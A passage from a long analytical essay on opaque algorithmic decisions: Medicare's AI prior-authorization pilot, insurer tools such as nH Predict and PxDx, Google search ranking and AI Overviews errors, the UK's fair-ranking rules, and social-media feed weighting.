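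The financial argument for WISeR is strongest for skin substitutes, which few of the affected patients receive. Of the roughly 1.1 million people who received one of the pilot's services in 2024, 86% had treatment for orthopedic pain and 9% received skin substitutes. Much of the saving on skin substitutes should happen even without WISeR.

### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the pilot in its current form, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about it. In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages, which *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more in October.

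In the first three months, two vendors alone refused more than 20,000 requests. Virtix, the vendor for Washington, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. The records also confirm that the quality penalty is only 5% to 10%.

The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson gives the details summarized here.

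| Vendor | Problem CMS raised | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Cited a compressed start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the release |
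| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal not working by an extended deadline | None in the release |

Zyter's failure matters for the wider argument. A refusal is easier to notice than a missing alert only if somebody sends the letter.

Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments and required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline. But the public learned of the letters only because EFF sued.

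Doctors in Ohio wrote on feedback forms that patients were crying in pain while they waited for an answer, and one said some cases had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. People with complaints are more likely to fill in such forms, so the forms can't show how common these delays were. Hanson also cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The state's hospital association ran the survey, and its members lose money when Medicare refuses to pay.

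### Clinician review and the Texas figures

CMS's main defense, given in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, is that "an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine" makes every recommendation against payment. EFF replies that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. Both could be right, since a clinician can sign every refusal and still follow the software nearly every time.

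The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the Washington Post, reports that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Of every 100 requests, about 38 were not approved at first and 22 of those were approved after review, so the physicians were clearly not just confirming the initial result.

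That is reassuring about the reviewers but less so about the first stage, because 22 of its 38 negative results (58%) were overturned. The first stage was not necessarily wrong in all 22, since a doctor might have left out a scan and supplied it later. If the software is only meant to approve the obvious cases and pass the others to a person, sending 38 on could be what CMS intended.

The final approval rate of 84% is lower than in Medicare Advantage, where rates often exceed 90%. CMS chose the pilot's services because it suspected overuse, so a lower rate would be expected if the reviews were working properly, but also if vendors were refusing too many requests. The figures come from one state early in the pilot and can't distinguish between these explanations.

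### What the records leave open

These records are not enough to determine how many of the refusals were wrong. A vendor may refuse a request because the treatment fails Medicare's medical criteria, but the participant guide also allows refusals for technical errors or missing documents. A doctor can resubmit a request many times, so 20,000 refusals may represent considerably fewer than 20,000 patients. CMS told Virtix that its denial patterns raised questions, which justifies an investigation but does not establish error. Measuring the error rate would require independent clinicians to review a sample of the files.

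The causes are just as unclear. CMS launched the pilot only about six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If it did, the early delays in Ohio can't have come from an AI judging that patients didn't need treatment. Genzeon's backlog of letters could reflect too few staff or faulty software. The financial incentive is the same in all six states, so comparing the vendors won't isolate its effect.

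EFF says little is known about how the vendors' algorithms work or what data their developers trained them on. Even a full technical description wouldn't answer the main question, which is how often clinicians depart from the software's advice.

A small experiment could test whether the software influences clinicians' decisions. Each vendor would record the software's recommendation before a clinician saw the file. Other clinicians at the vendor would review a random sample of the same files without seeing the recommendation. A regional contractor with no stake in the savings would do the same. A difference between the vendor's two groups of clinicians would suggest that the software was influencing decisions. If the vendor's clinicians refused more often than the contractor even without seeing the recommendation, incentives or training would be more likely causes of the extra refusals.

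CMS chose the six states partly to compare them with similar states outside the pilot. That comparison should eventually show how WISeR as a whole affected spending and health, but it won't show how much of the effect came from the AI.

### nH Predict and PxDx

Private insurers faced similar accusations before WISeR began. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. The tool compares the patient with a database of earlier patients. Their lengths of stay are an imperfect measure of how much care they needed, since some may have gone home because their insurance stopped paying.

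In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91, and his family paid for about a year of care after the insurer stopped covering it. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors' judgments although it knew the tool was usually wrong. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria. In *Denied by AI* (2023), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimates, which would make the tool much more than a planning aid.

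In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The case then moved into discovery, in which each side must hand over documents. The contract claim survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its own policy documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families could therefore win by showing that the company broke that promise, without the court deciding how accurate nH Predict is.

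Cigna's system, PxDx, was much simpler. It checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was on the company's list of accepted diagnoses for that test or procedure. If it wasn't, the bill went into a batch for a company doctor to deny. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

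Cigna replied that it used PxDx only for common, low-cost services, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Patients could still have to pay the bill. One patient, a doctor, was told in a letter signed by a Cigna medical director that his blood test was medically unnecessary. Patients could not tell from such a letter that the decision had taken about a second.

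PxDx is a useful test of what opacity contributes because the software was simple, like the hypothetical insurer's points formula. The company's secrecy about how it used the software was enough to hide the practice from patients. An interpretable model would not have helped them, because PxDx was effectively interpretable already. nH Predict's complexity may have done additional harm, but the lawsuit's main allegation, that employees had to follow the tool, would be just as serious if the tool had been a printed table.

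The case also shows that a clinician's signature on a refusal doesn't guarantee that they reviewed it properly. WISeR's rules require a medical review of each refusal, which would be more than Cigna's doctors were doing. CMS could publish how long reviewers spend on each file to help show whether patients get this review.

### Why reversal rates are weak evidence

The complaint against UnitedHealth puts nH Predict's error rate at over 90%, a number many news reports have repeated. According to the complaint, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

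At those percentages, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. If every appeal is decided correctly, at least 18 of the denials are wrong and at least 2 are right. The other 9,980 could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Even if patients appealed 1,000 denials and won 900, the error rate could still be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

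People who appeal probably differ from those who don't, so we can't safely narrow the range by assuming they are alike. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, and doctors are more willing to help them, which makes the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But some of the people with the strongest cases are too ill or confused to appeal, or die first, so the figures leave out their denials. Some reversals also reflect new documents rather than a mistake in the original decision.

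This is the problem of selective labels again, since the insurer learns whether a denial was right only when somebody contests it. A low number of appeals could mean that patients accept the decisions or that appealing is too much trouble. WISeR may produce very few formal appeals, because a patient must have the treatment before appealing, without expecting Medicare to pay for it. Its payment formula still counts an uncontested refusal as a saving.

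A random sample would give a far better estimate. If independent clinicians reviewed 400 randomly chosen, uncontested refusals and judged 60 of them wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. CMS says it already audits the vendors' decisions, so it could publish this figure for each vendor, provided it draws the cases at random and the auditors don't know what the software recommended.

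## Search ranking

When the sewing-machine site fell from the first page of results to the third, nobody wrote to its owner, whereas an insurer that refuses a treatment is supposed to send a letter. People looking for repair advice weren't told that they were no longer seeing his pages either. Much of what outsiders know about how Google makes such decisions comes from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google engineers testified under oath, and the case made redacted internal documents public.

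### From a query to ten links

Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, described the process to the court in October 2023. The web has trillions of pages, and Google keeps hundreds of billions of them in its index, which works like the index of a book. A page that isn't in the index can't appear in the results. When someone types a query, a retrieval step picks out tens of thousands of indexed pages that seem to match. Quick scoring cuts these to several hundred, then slower, more thorough scoring puts those in order, and the searcher typically sees ten of them.

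The scoring relies on signals, which are measurements of a page or of how well it fits the query. Google uses more than 100 raw signals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). In the department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim called three signals fundamental: the links pointing to a page, the words on it, and how long earlier visitors stayed before returning to the results. Together they measure whether a page is on topic. A separate quality score estimates how trustworthy the page is and mostly stays the same across queries.

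Parts of Google's ranking system are simple. Navboost records which results people clicked for each query over the past 13 months. Former Google engineer Eric Lehman testified that it is "just a big table", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*.

Google builds its main signals by adding up the logarithms of raw signals, each multiplied by its own weight. With logarithms, going from 10 links to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The invented example below uses base-2 logarithms, with a weight of 2 for matching words and 1 for the other signals.

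| | Links | Matching words | Clicks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing-machine site | 8 | 16 | 4 | 3 + 8 + 2 = 13 |
| Rival site | 64 | 8 | 64 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |

The rival leads by 5 points. It gains 3 from links and 4 from clicks, and loses 2 because its words match the query less well. Google's engineers have a tool that gives a similar breakdown for real searches. Nayak demonstrated it by searching for a professor's name, which brought up a table of the ten results with each one's score on every main signal. He could then pick any two results and see where they differed.

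If the owner of the sewing-machine site asks why a rival ranks above him, a Google engineer could look up much of the answer in about a minute. His problem is mainly what Müller calls shallow opacity.

### How well the engineers understand the learned parts

For years, Google largely avoided machine learning in ranking so that its engineers could work out what had gone wrong when results were bad. According to Nayak's testimony, reported by Fortune (2023), this changed in 2015, when Google introduced RankBrain, a neural network that scores how relevant a page is to a query. A later system, DeepRank, uses a language model that interprets each word using the words around it.

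DeepRank improved search results. Before it, someone who typed "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy" got a page about filling prescriptions. Afterward, the top result was about whether a friend or relative could pick up a patient's prescription, which is what the person wanted to know. Writing rules by hand to catch such differences across billions of queries would be very hard.

A third learned system, RankEmbed, turns every query and every page into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. If q is the list for the query and d the list for the page, it scores the page by

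q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ,

which is larger when the two lists follow the same pattern. The calculation is fast, but no single number in either list has to correspond to anything a person could name. Nayak's accounts of its weak points differ. In 2023 he said a version of it was especially helpful for rare queries, while the notes from 2025 warn that it can do poorly on them. Small sites like the sewing-machine one depend heavily on rare queries.

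Kim said that nearly every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank is "hand-crafted". Engineers fit an S-shaped curve to data and choose the threshold at which a signal starts to matter, so they know what to fix if something breaks. He thought Microsoft's heavier use of machine learning made Bing harder to repair. Google's engineers use the learned models' scores as additional ranking signals and balance them against the others. Nayak testified, "We don't turn over the ranking as a whole to these large models." Engineers also found they could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled traditional signals.

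These accounts suited Google. Both sets of notes come from calls with the expert witness Google used when fighting an order to share data with rivals, and Kim's remark about Bing is a competitor's opinion. But the 2025 notes agree with what Nayak had said under oath, and the debugging tool is hard to explain unless engineers use the breakdown. Engineers can see how much DeepRank's score contributed to a page's position. It is harder to see why DeepRank gave the page that score, and breaking the score into familiar parts explains it only approximately.

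The description may also be going out of date. By January 2025 Google was redesigning its search system "from the ground-up" and giving language models a larger role.

### How Google tests a change

Google employs about 16,000 people around the world to rate search results. They follow a 160-page public manual that explains what counts as relevant and reliable. Google combines their ratings into a score from 0 to 100 and uses it to compare versions of the ranking. It also tests changes on some users.

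Nayak told the court that clicks alone would be a poor guide because people click on sensational headlines even when the pages behind them are bad. A change that improves the quality of results can therefore look like a failure in a live test. Clicks also depend on position. An early signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Google's engineers found that it favored links already at the top, which is the feedback problem again, and one of them devised a correction.

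Rater scores are also poor at detecting the loss of small, specialized sites. Asked what a point on the 100-point scale meant, Nayak said that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Removing one good site about sewing machines therefore can't have a measurable effect. An update could push out thousands of such sites and still look like an improvement if results for common queries got slightly better. Raters judge only the results they are shown, so they won't notice that a site they have never heard of is missing.

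Searchers aren't much of a check on Google either. Nayak described internal research suggesting that people use Google more when its results improve, even though hardly anyone consciously notices the improvement. But Judge Mehta found that a 2020 Google study had shown the company would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. About nine in ten US searches went through Google, so few people had a second set of results to compare.

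A bad search result is much easier to notice than the absence of a good one. When Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" led to a Holocaust denial page, reporters could confirm it by typing in the query. Google then changed its ranking to put reliable pages first.

### Publishers who lose their visitors

In September 2023 Google updated its "helpful content" system, which was meant to demote pages written mainly to attract search traffic. In March 2024 it began another large update, which made that system part of its main ranking. Google later said the changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Many owners of small sites said they had lost almost all their search traffic.

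HouseFresh, a site that buys and tests air purifiers, published one of the most detailed complaints. In *How Google is killing independent sites like ours* (2024), Gisele Navarro and Danny Ashton argued that large magazines were outranking them with recommendations for products the magazines showed little sign of having tested. After Google's March update, they reported losing 91% of their visitors from Google. Google tells owners when an employee has penalized their site by hand, but HouseFresh received no such notice and no specific reason for the fall.

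A search engine can demote a site without making an error, because any update that moves one site up moves another down. In its advice to site owners, Google compares a core update to revising a list of favorite restaurants, where a place can drop off because new ones opened, without having done anything wrong. Owners whose sites rose had no reason to write about it, so a thousand sincere complaints would be consistent with an update that improved the results for nearly everyone.

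Still, some of the complaints appear to have been justified. In March 2024 Google announced a policy against "site reputation abuse", in which well-known sites publish other companies' material to take advantage of their high ranking. It later applied the policy to product-review sections of some major news brands, which were similar to what HouseFresh had objected to. In October 2024 Google invited about 20 independent publishers to a private meeting at its headquarters. One guest, Joshua Tyler of the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot, wrote afterward that Google staff had told the group there was nothing wrong with their content but had no remedy to offer.

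Google could measure how often the updates were wrong by showing raters a random sample of demoted pages next to the pages that replaced them, without revealing which was which, and asking which better answered the query. It presumably has most of the data already. If it has run this test separately for small sites, it hasn't published the result, so a repairman whose visitors disappear can't tell whether his page was replaced by a better one or demoted by mistake.

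### What a ranking does to a searcher's opinions

A publisher can at least track its traffic, but searchers can't see what a ranking left out, and experiments suggest that the order of results alone can change their minds. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the American experiments, participants read short descriptions of two candidates in an Australian election they knew little about, then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same 30 results, but one group got those favoring one candidate first, another got those favoring the other first, and a control group got a mixture.

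In the large online experiment, with 2,100 Americans, the number who preferred the candidate favored by the search results rose by 37.1%. This increase is relative to the number who preferred that candidate before searching. If 40 of 100 people prefer a candidate before searching and 55 do afterward, the increase is 15/40, or 37.5%, but support has risen by 15 percentage points. Few participants noticed that the results were slanted, and even fewer did when the researchers put one opposing result near the top.

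The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 election, with real candidates and people who had not yet voted. Slanted rankings had an effect of only about 10%. These voters had heard months of campaigning, as most voters have, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to a real election. Even this effect was measured by a questionnaire immediately after a single session. The experiments tested what slanted rankings could do and give no evidence that any search engine had slanted its results.

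Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the online experiment in 2017 and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning that the results were biased cut it to 22.1%, a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8%, and alternating results for each candidate eliminated it. In an independent study, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Tim Draws and colleagues showed people with mild opinions on five debated topics a balanced set of results, with the order biased to varying degrees, but the order did not affect how much their opinions changed. Exploratory analysis suggested that people moved toward whichever view was more common among the pages they looked at. If that is right, a ranking influences people by determining which pages they open, and someone who reads widely will be harder to sway.

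#### Outside the laboratory

Robertson and his colleagues later studied what Google shows people in ordinary use. For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the results Google showed them, the results they clicked and the other sites they visited during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. The news people chose was more partisan, and more often unreliable, than the news in their search results. Republicans and Democrats also differed far more in the news they read than in the news Google showed them.

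This is good evidence against the idea that Google traps people in partisan bubbles, but weaker evidence against the manipulation that Epstein and Robertson had worried about. If everyone's results tilted slightly toward one candidate, Republicans and Democrats would still see similar pages, so a comparison between the two groups could miss the tilt.

### From links to generated answers

People can compare sources by reading several links, but since 2024 Google has put an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above the links for many searches. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one, so hardly anyone was checking the sources.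 The lower rate of clicks on ordinary results may be because questions that trigger a summary need fewer clicks.

Generated answers can also depend more heavily on the learned parts of ranking. Google uses FastSearch, which is built on RankEmbed, to supply its Gemini models with web pages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies found that FastSearch is faster than ordinary search because it retrieves fewer documents, but that its results are lower quality. The model then writes an answer from those pages, and there is no equivalent of Nayak's table for an incorrect sentence in that answer.

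In *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice* (Guardian, January 2026), Andrew Gregory reported several dangerous errors. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said patients need the opposite, because those who can't keep their weight up may not be fit enough for chemotherapy or surgery. Another wrongly listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. A third gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for a patient's age or sex, so someone with serious liver disease could conclude their results were fine and skip a follow-up appointment. Neither that person nor Google would be likely to connect the missed appointment with the search.

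Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the overviews linked to reputable sources, and that they were about as accurate as the short extracts it had shown above results for years. It then stopped showing overviews for the liver-test questions the Guardian had asked, although the newspaper found that slightly different wording could still produce one. The investigation established that serious errors occur, but not how common they are, because the reporters were looking for errors.

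The New York Times tried to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews in April 2026. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions from a standard benchmark through Google and judged 91% of the overviews correct, up from 85% the previous October, before Google switched to a newer model. More than half of the correct answers cited pages that didn't fully support them, so even a careful reader would find it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones. Google objected that the benchmark contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. That is a reasonable objection to using 9% as the error rate for everyday searches. The actual rate could be lower, though it could be higher for medical questions, where the right answer often depends on the patient. Google could settle the matter by having doctors check a random sample of real health overviews and publishing the results.

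### The case for keeping ranking secret

Google's best argument for secrecy is that spammers would exploit anything it revealed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes a January 2026 affidavit in which Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity." She was objecting to a court order that Google give qualified competitors certain data about every page in its index, including its spam score. Spammers often buy or hack respectable sites and fill them with junk, and they could use a leaked list of scores to find the sites Google trusts most. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for oral argument as soon as December 9.

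Reid's view has some historical support. Once people knew that links raised a page's rank, they built sites whose only purpose was to link to others. Content farms paid students 50 cents an article to write thousands of pages that would rank well, Kim recalled, and Google had to set up a team to deal with them.

Yet search companies already disclose a good deal. Google publishes its rating manual, partly so that site owners know what it is looking for. When phones became common, it announced that pages designed for them would rank higher in searches from phones, and it gave developers tools for making their pages load faster. Microsoft lists Bing's main criteria in rough order of importance, beginning with relevance and quality. These disclosures haven't made search unusable. Whether a criterion can be safely disclosed seems to depend on how easily it can be faked. The easiest way to satisfy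 a rule about phone-friendly pages is to make a phone-friendly page, whereas a link takes almost no effort to create and need not reflect anyone's opinion of the page.

Internal Google documents leaked in 2024 named many ranking signals, but Kim pointed out that they didn't include the curves and thresholds. Those numbers are the sensitive part, because a spammer needs them to know how far a page can go before a detector flags it.

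Whether Google should explain demotions to individual sites is a harder question than either side tends to admit. An honest repairman would benefit from learning that a sitewide quality score had lowered his pages' ranking. But a spammer who owns 1,000 sites could change one thing on each, collect 1,000 explanations and learn much about how the detector works. Google could limit this by giving only broad reasons, and only to sites with a long record. The risk of spam is no reason to withhold figures on how often raters disagree with a demotion, or how small sites fare compared with large ones, because those figures wouldn't help anyone write better spam.

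### The UK's fair-ranking rules

British businesses told the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), that Google's ranking was unfair and opaque and held them back from investing, according to SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK* (2026). On June 17, 2026, the CMA imposed a fair-ranking requirement on Google. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until December 17 to comply, so the rules are not yet in effect.

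The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria. Google may not consider whether a publisher buys its advertisements or has refused to let Google use its content in generative AI. It must judge its own services by the same criteria as its competitors', with an exemption of up to six months for testing new features. The rules cover the ranking and presentation of unpaid results inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but not the accuracy of the generated text. A separate requirement, described in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), gives publishers control over how Google's generative AI uses their content.

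Google must also publish enough information about how it ranks results, and warn publishers before important changes. If publishers could do something to avoid or soften the effect, they get at least 30 business days' notice. For other changes that may cause significant shifts in ranking, they get 15, but only if the change is one that "Google can explain". A learned model whose effects Google can't explain could therefore reorder results without notice, unless publishers had some way to respond. This exception is understandable, since Google can't announce what it doesn't know, but it makes the notice requirement weakest where ranking is most opaque and gives Google a reason not to look too hard for an explanation.

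The complaints process makes a similar distinction. A publisher penalized manually by a Google employee can request reconsideration and must get a substantive answer, but one who has lost visitors because of an update can only send feedback. If at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days of the update, Google has to pass the details to the CMA. Pooling complaints is useful because an owner who sees only his own traffic can't tell an unlucky month from a pattern. The owner of the sewing-machine site could become one of the 50, but he still wouldn't be entitled to an answer about his own pages.

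## News feeds

The retired teacher opens a social network and reads whatever is there, without entering a query as a search engine user would. She still follows the town newspaper, which still posts every morning, but a ranking model now places other posts above the newspaper's.

### How a feed scores posts

Each time she opens the app, the platform collects posts she might see, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. A model estimates the probability that she will react to each post in various ways. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

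score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

A model trained on users' past behavior estimates the probabilities (p), and people at the company choose the weights (w). In April 2023, Twitter (now X) used ten such predictions, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

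In this example, which uses invented figures, post A is the newspaper's photograph of a reopened bridge, and post B is a cousin's complaint about the town's drivers.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (bridge) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Post B (complaint) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

If all three reactions count equally, the bridge comes first, but if a comment or a share counts five times as much as a like, the complaint comes first. The model makes the same predictions in both cases, so testing it wouldn't reveal that the weights had changed.

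### Facebook's 2018 weights

In 2018 Facebook changed its weights to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. CNN reported the new weights from a leaked internal note. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and an RSVP to an event was worth 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment could count as significant if it had at least five or so different words. If the people involved weren't close, Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 for members of the same group or by 0.3 for strangers.

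"You should be ashamed of yourself" has six different words, so it could count as much as 30 likes. If every comment in the example is long enough to qualify and nobody adds text to a reshare, the bridge post scores 0.45 and the complaint post scores 1.34, before any adjustment for closeness.

Facebook used experiments to set these weights, rather than asking readers what they valued. In the experiments, described in a CNN story carried by the television station KVIA, some posts got extra likes and others got extra comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The weights therefore at least partly measured what keeps people posting, which can include long arguments that nobody is glad to have read.

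Some of Facebook's staff thought the change had backfired. Political Wire's *Memos show how Facebook rewarded outrage and toxicity* (2021) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of leaked documents, in which staff warned that Facebook was becoming angrier. Company researchers had found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reactions, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook that the change had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*.

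BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in 2018 about how its news feed ranked posts. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported his example, a BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed or argued with one another about race. At 30 points per comment and one per like, 16,000 comments count for as much as 480,000 likes. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble getting noticed.

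Peretti's business depended on posts that spread, and a party that campaigns negatively has an incentive to blame an algorithm. Facebook also changed the feed for everyone, so there was no comparison group. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab described data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive topics had risen and the "angry" reaction dominated many pages, but it cautioned that this might have happened without the change. Facebook made a similar point in its defense, as Fox Business reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The leaked documents are better evidence that the company's researchers suspected harm than of how much harm there was.

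Facebook's feed-ranking weights, like Cigna's PxDx, were simple but secret. Readers had no way to connect an angrier feed with weights they had never seen, but people inside Facebook made the connection within about a year, so such harm does not always go unnoticed. According to Newser, Zuckerberg resisted some of the proposed fixes because he worried that people would use Facebook less.

### A fault the engineers couldn't trace

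Facebook's engineers also faced a harmful error they couldn't explain when misinformation suddenly surged in the News Feed in October 2021. Facebook normally demotes posts that its outside fact-checkers have flagged, but the feed was promoting some of them, which increased their views by as much as 30% worldwide. The surge faded after a few weeks, then kept coming back until the engineers fixed the problem on March 11, 2022. The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* made the problem public, drawing on an internal report that called it a "massive ranking failure".

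To see how a fault like this could work, suppose the complaint about drivers includes a false claim, and Facebook halves the score of any post with a fact-checker's flag. With weights of 1, 5 and 5, the complaint falls from 0.34 to 0.17, below the bridge post at 0.20. If the step that halves the score fails, the complaint returns to the top, and nothing on the teacher's screen would suggest it belonged lower.

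The internal report estimated that the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks", which doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful. A spokesman for Facebook's parent company, Meta, said the coverage had "vastly overstated" the bug. He said in his statement, quoted by TechHQ, that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on problematic content, but Meta didn't publish figures that would let anyone check this.

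Meta said the cause was a software bug, and Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) dates its origin to 2019. If so, the bug was in the system for about two years before anyone noticed an effect. It may have had no effect during that time, or effects too small to notice.

*Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) treats the episode as a sign of a wider failure of control. One bug is weak evidence for that, but it does undermine the assumption that a company understands its ranking because it owns the code. Facebook had the weights, the software and a record of every view. Its engineers could see the surge in those records, yet they needed about five months to find the cause. An outside auditor with the same access would probably have taken longer.

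### The case for ranking over time order

Instead of ranking posts, a platform could show the newest first, as social networks once did. The platforms' best reply is that people follow accounts that post more than they can read. Suppose the teacher follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day, and she has time to read 100 of the 1,500 posts. With the newest first, she would see whatever people posted shortly before she opened the app. The newspaper's morning posts would be far down the page by evening, even if she most wanted to read those. An account that posts 50 times a day would also take up 50 times as much of a feed as one that posts once.

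Ranking posts can also reduce the share of untrustworthy content in a feed. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to give a random group of consenting users a feed in time order for three months. The study had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ordinary ranked feed than in the time-ordered one. People with the ranked feed also spent much more time on both platforms.

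However, the ranked feed in that comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election, in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

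In the experiment, the ranked feed had 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the time-ordered feed. If the emergency changes had reduced the amount in the ranked feed by 24% throughout, the usual ranking would have had roughly 59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78% as much as the time-ordered feed. That would still be about 22% less, compared with the 41% reduction in the experiment.

The calculation mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy". Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organization's ratings of news sites. The changes were in force for only part of the experiment, so 24% may be too large an adjustment, but a surge of election rumors may have hidden some of the changes' effect. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that ranking can curb misinformation when a company wants it to. Some Facebook employees said the company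 dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth.

#### What readers say they want

Time spent on a platform is weak evidence that people like what they see there, since they can spend it on things they later wish they had skipped. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

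Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the time-ordered ones by 0.18. The ranked political tweets were angrier by 0.75 standard deviations. If anger follows a bell curve, the average ranked political tweet was angrier than about 77% of the time-ordered ones. The ranked tweets also attacked the other side more often, and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

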